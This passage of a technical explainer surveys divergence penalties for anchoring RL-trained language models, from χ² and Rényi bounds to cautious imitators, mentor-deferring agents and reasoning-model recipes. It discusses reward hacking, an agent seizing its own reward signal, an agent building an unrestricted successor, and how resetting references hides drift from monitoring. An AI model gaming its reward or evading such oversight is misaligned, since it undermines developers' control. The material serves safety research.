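Total variation is the weakest of the four distances. It measures only how much probability moves, so a policy can shift as much probability as the limit allows to the action with the highest proxy reward, even if the reference never takes that action. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite value of any of the other three distances rules out actions that the reference never takes.

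For χ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to the standard deviation of the reward under the reference times the square root of the χ² divergence. If the probability of exceeding t were t⁻³ instead of t⁻², the standard deviation would be 0.87, and a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 could gain at most 0.87. A KL limit would still allow a gain of any size. With t⁻², the variance is infinite and χ² gives no strict limit, but a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 could match the gain of 20 only by using rewards as high as about 10⁸⁸.

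Capping the density ratio, which is how the quantilizer bounds harm, requires the weakest assumption about the reward, but it limits good answers as much as bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues place three of these distances in one family, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. They prove that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 keeps the proxy gain finite for a class of heavy tails that fall faster than any power law. The t⁻² example lies outside that class and requires an order above 2. Limiting the proxy gain removes the incentive to pursue ever more extreme errors, but it does not ensure that the true reward rises.

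They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters under penalties of orders 1 to 10, with a stronger reward model supplying the gold reward. Because ordinary reward models seemed light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off under higher orders. The comparison used β = 1 throughout, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

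The best distance can depend on the prompt. The KL penalty weights answers by an exponential function of the proxy reward, while χ² uses a linear function cut off at zero. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose a rule between these two for each prompt by estimating the tail of its scores. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, so their method does not test the theorem about unbounded rewards.

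### χ² preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² suits anchoring because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the same inequality as before, the average error under the new policy is at most

(root-mean-square error under the reference) · √(1 + χ²).

Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on some answers that it overrates by 100, and the reference gives those answers one time in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.1. A policy that gives those answers 1% of the time has an average error of 1. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats, but its χ² divergence is 100. The average error can be at most the root-mean-square error times √(1 + χ²), which here is 0.1 × √101, or just over 1. In this sense a χ² penalty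 is an uncertainty penalty, with uncertainty estimated from how rarely the reference gives an answer.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats β · ln ρ as the reward of an answer, χPO uses

β · (ρ + ln ρ)

The ρ comes from the χ² penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. A χ² penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and the formula then can't recover its reward. The logarithm prevents this. χPO also limits how far apart the rewards of two answers can be.

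If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this combined penalty has a density ratio of at most 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the ratio can approach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. A KL penalty can therefore be a weak constraint even when the reward has a maximum.

With a pure χ² penalty of (β/2) · χ², the best policy multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (r̂ − m)/β, where m is the reference's average estimated reward, as long as no result is negative. In the three-action example with β = 0.5, this policy takes the bad action C about 4% of the time, compared with 16% under the KL penalty. If C's estimate were 5 instead of 2, the figures would be 10% and 99%. The χ² penalty limits the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't identify which estimate is bad. It still raises C's probability above the reference's 1%, and the true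 reward falls from 0.465 to 0.31.

Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

R · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(N/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of human comparisons, N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is the comparison policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². The data need to cover only one good policy, as in the guarantees for pessimism. In a small example, the shortfall of χPO shrinks as 1/√n, while that of DPO shrinks only as 1/ln n for any choice of β. With a million comparisons, those rates are 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constant factors.

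The guarantee has practical weaknesses. The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 when R is 1 but about 22,000 when R is 5. The best β depends on C, which a developer does not know, and a β chosen without it replaces √C with C. In either case, β should shrink as data accumulate, so the anchor loosens. (*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that certain distances, though not KL, make a separate pessimistic estimate unnecessary.)

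The first experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the win rates of the final models.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods were within the margin of error of each other. A poor choice of β or too much training does far less harm with χPO.

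### Distance between visited states

In a task with many steps, what the distance compares can matter more than the formula used to calculate it. RLHF compares the two policies' probabilities for each action. *Correlated Proxies* proposes comparing their occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

One of its tests shows why, using a simulator in which a program gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that its actions always look similar, but the patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range over time. A penalty on visited states detects this drift. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true reward in general.

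With occupancy measures, such a guarantee exists. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a new policy can gain at most √χ² from the remainder, so

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

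Suppose the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.43 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, it could fall by as much as 0.45, so improvement is not guaranteed.

The researchers tested the idea in five environments. They could not calculate occupancy measures directly, so they trained a network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions and used its output to estimate the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

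| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
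| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions did no better than the base policy. Penalties on visited states and actions, using either KL or χ², closed more than 80% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The choice of χ² over KL made a large difference only in the gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes and can exploit the proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. In pandemic control, where the program sets the level of lockdown, every penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The best result there, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. In RLHF, χ² beat KL by less than the variation between KL runs.

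These results are for each method's best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would need a method that still works when the strength is poorly chosen, and χ² and occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of strengths. The theorem also suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the unknown true reward.

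Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL over visited states does not fix its weakness with heavy-tailed errors, since a policy can visit a rare state with an enormous proxy reward while raising KL only slightly. Measuring visited states also changes nothing for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answers do not affect which prompts it receives. It does make a difference when a language model works through many turns or uses tools, since each action then helps determine the situations the model faces next.

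## When the reference model is only an imitation of the trusted one

Limiting distance from the reference policy protects people only if the reference behaves well, and the reference is usually a learned imitation of people the developers trust. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail in new situations because the reference is only an imitation. A careful imitator cannot rule out simple behaviors that its demonstrators would never show, so an optimizer can adopt one with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence. The researchers propose anchoring instead to an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty by asking for help when plausible models of the demonstrators disagree.

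### Close to the imitation, far from the demonstrators

Let π_T be the trusted policy, π_ref the imitation of it and π the new policy. Three divergences matter:

- KL(π_T ‖ π_ref), which training the imitation makes small
- KL(π ‖ π_ref), which anchoring makes small
- KL(π ‖ π_T), which is the one people care about

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(π ‖ π_T) can be large even when the other two divergences are tiny. In the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues, this divergence was infinite because the imitation gave a small probability to an action that the demonstrators never take. It would be infinite for any probability above zero.

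An imitation should avoid ruling actions out, because KL(π_T ‖ π_ref) becomes infinite if the imitation gives zero probability to an action that the demonstrators take even one time in a million.

### A cheap switch in a new situation

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrators' actions and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the programs' predictions using those weights.

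Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes x. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, some policy is worth more than v and has a KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its lifetime, of at most

Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(z) + d.

U is the reward function, z is v times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for a few general instructions.

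To prove this, take any program that the imitator considers. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The two make the same predictions until E, so no data from before E can change that ratio. Across all programs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief therefore goes to programs that switch to the high-reward policy π at E. For every sequence of later actions a,

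π_ref(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a).

The log ratio ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is then at most Δ · ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence. If Δ were 30 bits, the KL divergence from the switch would be at most 21 nats, no matter how many steps the policy then ran.

Neither of the remedies for heavy-tailed rewards removes this problem. Capping the reward doesn't help because the theorem already assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1. Changing the distance measure doesn't help either, because the proof limits the density ratio for every sequence, not just on average. A very strict cap on that ratio would still block the switch. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 over whole lifetimes allows a ratio of only 10, or 3.3 bits, but it also gives up most of the benefit of optimization on long tasks.

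The policy can imitate the reference without any KL penalty until a suitable event occurs. More training data makes the simplest new event more complex, but only extremely slowly. After 900 million steps, for example, the billionth step is still a new event and is very easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

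Whether a high-reward policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could seize control of its own reward signal and hold it at the maximum. If only unsafe strategies like this can keep reward near the maximum permanently, and the agent is capable enough to find them, a KL limit above Δ · ln 2 allows them even if no demonstrator ever did anything similar.

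### A teacher that learned silence

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument with the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which only predicts text. In a simulated chat, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played a student. A small language model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of the scores. Mixtral also served as the reference policy for the teacher's messages. Each chat ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

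The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a policy network that kept the total KL divergence for each chat within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and short turns left room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the teacher stayed silent less reliably.

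Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. After several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added little further divergence. The researchers then doubled the length of the chats without raising the budgets, which halved the KL divergence available per token. Empty messages became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, and their frequency stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL divergence of a conversation instead of the average per token.

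GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher.

| | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does in about one in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers lines like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy playing the teacher moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral, the reference model. They did not check this against the training text.

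The experiment did not test the premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. In the theorem, such a policy is simple because an instruction to maximize a given reward is short. Silence was probably close to the best strategy in the experiment, but it is simple to describe whatever the reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and it learned from unvetted text, so some of its odd behavior may be an accurate imitation of bad data.

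### Putting uncertainty into the anchor

The remedy uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed for settings where a mistake can't be undone by starting again. It ranks many models of the demonstrator by their posterior weight, meaning how probable each is given the demonstrations so far. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns:

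π_min(a) = min over plausible models m of m(a).

If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

The reference policy in the three-action example could be the average of two models:

| | Weight | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 85% | 10% | 5% | – |
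| Weighted average | – | 89% | 10% | 1% | – |
| Lowest probability | – | 85% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

With the average as its reference and β = 0.5, the anchored policy takes the bad action C 16% of the time and earns −0.37. With the lowest probabilities as its reference, it never takes C, however high C's estimated reward is. If it always chooses for itself, it takes A 85% of the time and B 15%, and earns 0.53.

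The guarantee has a short proof. If the trusted policy is one of the plausible models, π_min(a) ≤ π_T(a) for every action, because a minimum can't exceed any of its members. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(π ‖ π_min) = E_π[ln(π(a)/π_min(a))] ≥ E_π[ln(π(a)/π_T(a))] = KL(π ‖ π_T).

A policy within 10 nats of π_min is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted policy. A program that switches to maximizing reward at a new event can still count as plausible, but it can only lower the probabilities of actions and make the imitator ask for help more often. For this reason, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the method, presents it as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, learned models that pursue their own goals.

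The trusted policy stays among the plausible models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. This requires the imitator to include the trusted policy among its candidate models, and α to be far below w. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* names both requirements as its main weaknesses. Any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and developers would have to estimate w without knowing the trusted policy.

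### The number of questions

A toy test suggests that the imitator can become fairly independent. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three demanding clients. Each recommendation specified four yes-or-no features, which the demonstrator picked at random with probabilities that suited the client. A client would quit if there was strong evidence that the recommendations came from the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered 3¹² = 531,441 models, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations.

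The proven limit is much weaker. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

With equal starting weights for all the models, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the toy test. The theorem guarantees that questions eventually become rare but gives no useful estimate of when.

A language model would face a harder problem because it chooses so many tokens. If plausible models left 5% of the probability unassigned at each token, the chance of writing 256 tokens without asking for help would be 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two in a million.

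Developers could avoid the questions by rescaling the lowest probabilities to add up to 1, as PEPO does with its ensemble of policies, but this weakens the guarantee. If the lowest probabilities add up to Z, the new policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy can exceed its KL divergence from the rescaled reference by up to ln(1/Z). If Z is 0.95 at every token, the excess can reach 0.05 nats per token, or 13 nats over 256 tokens, more than the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment.

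### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Asking for help can also make an agent safer when it has no anchor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that is uncertain about how the world works. It collects the most probable models of the world until they account for a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

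Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

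Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event E for the first time, as long as a program can recognize E within certain limits on time and memory. Nobody has to specify E in advance. The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Experience cannot rule out this world before E happens. If the agent considers this world plausible, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

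This resembles the proof against the KL anchor, but uncertainty has the opposite effect. In that proof, an optimizer can switch at E with only a small KL penalty because the imitator can't rule out the switch. Here, an agent that can't rule out a disaster at E has a reason to avoid causing E.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the imagined disaster world starts with a weight of one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires the agent's plausible models to cover all but 10⁻¹¹ of its belief, and covering only 95% would guarantee nothing.

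The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, at any level of pessimism.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it expects that a novel action could improve its reward only slightly but might bring −L. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It does so at the latest when the probability of a permanent loss reaches 2/(L+1), which is 0.2% when L is 999. A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. The chance that a random takeover begins at a given step is 10%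 at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in K(E), the complexity of E, doubles the required L. The proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety is proportional to L, so covering events that are 20 bits more complex multiplies that limit by about a million. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks these restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

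Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that standard methods can learn, the rate of asking and the regret can both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this second result to tasks with irreversible steps and infinitely many states, for agents that can transfer knowledge between similar states.

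### Practical approximations

Nobody has yet applied these ideal methods to a large language model. The imitator and the 2020 agent are tractable only with very simple sets of models, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of imitators may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important explanation of the demonstrators' behavior. Reward models that share pretraining also share errors, and imitators could too.

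*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains five imitators on resampled demonstrations, long enough that they fit the data but still differ outside it. The learner's reward is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. This penalizes uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, but it lacks the guarantee that comes from considering every plausible model.

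In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) obtain a guarantee with a small set of policies. Their agent follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of several others, called validators, would act differently. A few validators are enough. If 20 policies are drawn at random from those that fit the data, each has at most a 5% chance of being the first to depart from the agent's policy. So if one of them is the demonstrator's, the other 19 will stop the agent in time with at least 95% probability. A game-theoretic argument extends this to the worst case.

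Goel and colleagues also cover cases where no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly, with guarantees that weaken gradually as the mismatch grows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* required an exact match. But their method needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, such as dashcam videos from a new city, although these don't have to include the demonstrator's actions. It also ignores any harm that occurs after the agent stops, so a car that halted in the middle of a highway would count as safe.

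For language models, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to complete answers. Suppose at least s of k models are safe, but nobody knows which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

With s = 1, accepted answers follow the lowest-probability rule. The algorithm abstains after rejecting R answers in a row. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

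How often the algorithm abstains depends on overlap. For two models, this is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they give each answer. With three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time at R = 10. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. They expect more overlap on short, tightly specified answers.

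*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention and excludes models that its algorithm identifies as unsafe for a task. Without information about which models are unsafe, always answering weakens the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues' result implies that if the lowest probability that any model gives each answer adds up to 1% over all answers, a method that never abstains can at best limit the risk to 100 times that of the safest model.

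### The limit on performance

Even a perfect version of the pessimistic anchor would limit what an agent can achieve. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could still consistently do what its demonstrators manage once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues expect that this could allow somewhat better than human performance, but acknowledge it could hold back a much more capable system. For example, people could recognize a cure for a disease even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Rewarding the cure could lead an agent to those steps, but anchoring the agent to human behavior could prevent it from taking them.

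Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has the same limitation, because it treats good and bad novelty alike. If no mentor can achieve a result, the agent may be unable to achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, but someone would first have to show that those mentors are safe.

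## Reasoning-model training without a KL penalty

An anchor to human behavior can keep a model from finding solutions that people would not have thought of. Partly for this reason, developers of reasoning models have mostly loosened the anchor. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and developers train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly give the KL penalty a very small weight or leave it out. Other features of training still slow the policy's drift, but none limits its total distance from the starting model. Checkable rewards remove much of the uncertainty that made an anchor necessary, but only the uncertainty about the outcome that the checker tests.

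### Published recipes

Most of these recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The original version's objective also subtracts β times the trained model's KL divergence from a reference model.

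*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept this penalty with a β of 0.001, compared with the fixed β of 0.05 that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives for open-instruct, a current training library. Two months after *DeepSeek-R1*, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty. *MiMo* (2025), *Magistral* (2025) and *UloRL* (2025) soon did the same. By December, *Olmo 3* (2025) called the removal common practice and cited GLM-4.5, another open model, as an example.

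DeepSeek itself kept the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained its specialist models with settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. More recently, *Learning When to Think* (2026) set the penalty coefficient β to zero to train a model that decides how long to reason.

| Recipe | KL weight β | Stated reason |
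|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | balances exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | 0 | the policy moves far from the initial model anyway |
| *MiMo* | 0 | better performance, with no loss of stability |
| *Magistral* | 0 | the policy moves far anyway, and a reference copy costs compute |
| *UloRL* | 0 | follows DAPO |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 | freer updates, with no overoptimization or instability |
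| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies; weak or 0 in domains such as mathematics | better performance |
| *Learning When to Think* | 0 | the base model rarely gives quick answers or stops reasoning early |

The table covers only developers who publish their recipes. *DAPO* points out that OpenAI's post about o1, an early reasoning model, left out key technical details. The published recipes therefore may not represent practice at closed laboratories.

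### The case for dropping the penalty

Most of the stated reasons for removing the penalty concern performance, stability or computing resources. The policy moves far from the initial model anyway, which explains why a penalty would hinder training but does not show that the movement is harmless. The benefit of removing the penalty is also hard to isolate. DAPO raised a model's score on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, but the paper attributes this gain to five other changes and does not test the KL penalty separately.

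*DeepSeek-R1* explains that PPO applies the KL penalty at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the answer. If each token adds 0.01 nats, the total is 10 nats for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 100 for one of 10,000. The penalty may therefore discourage the long reasoning that the training is supposed to produce.

Part of the penalty's bad reputation may come from a flaw in how GRPO estimated it. The usual estimate of the KL divergence for a sampled token is x − ln x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, x is 1,000, and the estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to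 its probability under the policy that produced the sample. When those two probabilities are equal, the weight falls to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek found that the old estimate gave noisy updates that gradually lowered the quality of the model's samples. Even with the correction, a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics.

### What still slows the policy

Without the KL penalty, GRPO still limits updates through clipping, which does not use the reference model. It divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once this ratio leaves a set range in the direction that training favors, the token stops contributing to the update. According to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, clipping helps a model learn conservatively when it takes several gradient steps on one batch.

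In DAPO's example, the usual upper limit of 1.2 lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to only 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. To let rare tokens rise faster, DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8. The comparison starts afresh with each new batch, so clipping limits how much a probability can change per round but not how far it can move over many rounds. At 1.28 per round, a token could go from one in a million to near certainty in 56 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used an upper limit of 11, which would allow the same change in 6 rounds.

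Clipping also affects few updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) measured a clipped share of about 0.04% in standard training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A modified method with a much wider clipping range, from 0 to 5, reduced that share to less than 0.0001%, and average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 47.7%.

Low learning rates also slow the policy's drift from its starting model. DAPO used a rate of one millionth, and DeepSeek-R1 used three millionths. But a small change in a network's weights can cause a large change in its behavior, so a low rate does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the starting model.

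Training on the model's own samples imposes a stronger limit, because training can reinforce an answer only after the model produces it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without first fine-tuning it on examples, learned from 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. An answer whose probability stayed at one in 100 million would probably never have appeared. A policy can still reach such an answer gradually if training reinforces intermediate behavior that makes it more likely.

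The reward also stops changing the policy on a problem when all of the sampled answers are correct, because their advantages are then zero. DAPO discards such problems and samples others until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This makes training more efficient, but it also keeps the updates from shrinking as the policy solves more problems.

Finally, developers can stop early. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards from a learned preference model only in the final 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. This resembles the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acted much like ending training sooner.

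### Drift and forgetting

DAPO and Magistral don't quantify how far training moves the policy from the starting model when they explain why they dropped the KL penalty, but the distance need not be large. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is only 4.6 nats away in KL divergence. That policy produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model.

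Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to favor those with a small KL divergence from the base model, while fine-tuning on supplied answers can end up arbitrarily far away. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. At similar performance on that task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better than fine-tuning did.

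A model that forgets less than it would under fine-tuning can still forget a substantial amount. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty for models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks, but it consistently did worse on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the worse general results to forgetting as the model moved further from the reference model, and says that reasoning itself can also gradually degrade.

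The models' text also showed signs of drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for using the right language, which slightly lowered performance. DAPO's developers found gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, so they changed how the training weighted long answers. Both remedies target faults that people had already noticed, while an anchor also discourages unforeseen ones.

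### Resetting the reference

DeepSeek-R1 replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 26 references in succession.

The formula for the best anchored policy shows how the permitted moves add up. If each stage reaches its optimum and the next stage uses that optimum as its reference, then after n stages with the same reward

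π_n(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(n · r̂(a)/β).

Running n stages therefore has the same effect as dividing β by n. The table shows this for the three-action example with β = 2, which keeps the bad action C rare in a single stage.

| Stages | Probability of C | True reward | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 16% | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
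| 7 | 64% | −2.98 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 94% | −4.66 | 0.02 | 4.1 |

No stage moves the policy more than 0.07 nats from its current reference, so a developer who monitored only that distance would see nothing unusual. Measuring the distance from the original model as well would reveal the drift, but the developer would need to keep a copy of that model.

DeepSeek-V4 instead uses KL divergence to combine specialist models. After training more than ten specialists with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained one model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from all of them. This keeps the final model close to its references, but those references were themselves optimized for reward. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the combined model will tend to copy the exploit.

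### Checkers and their gaps

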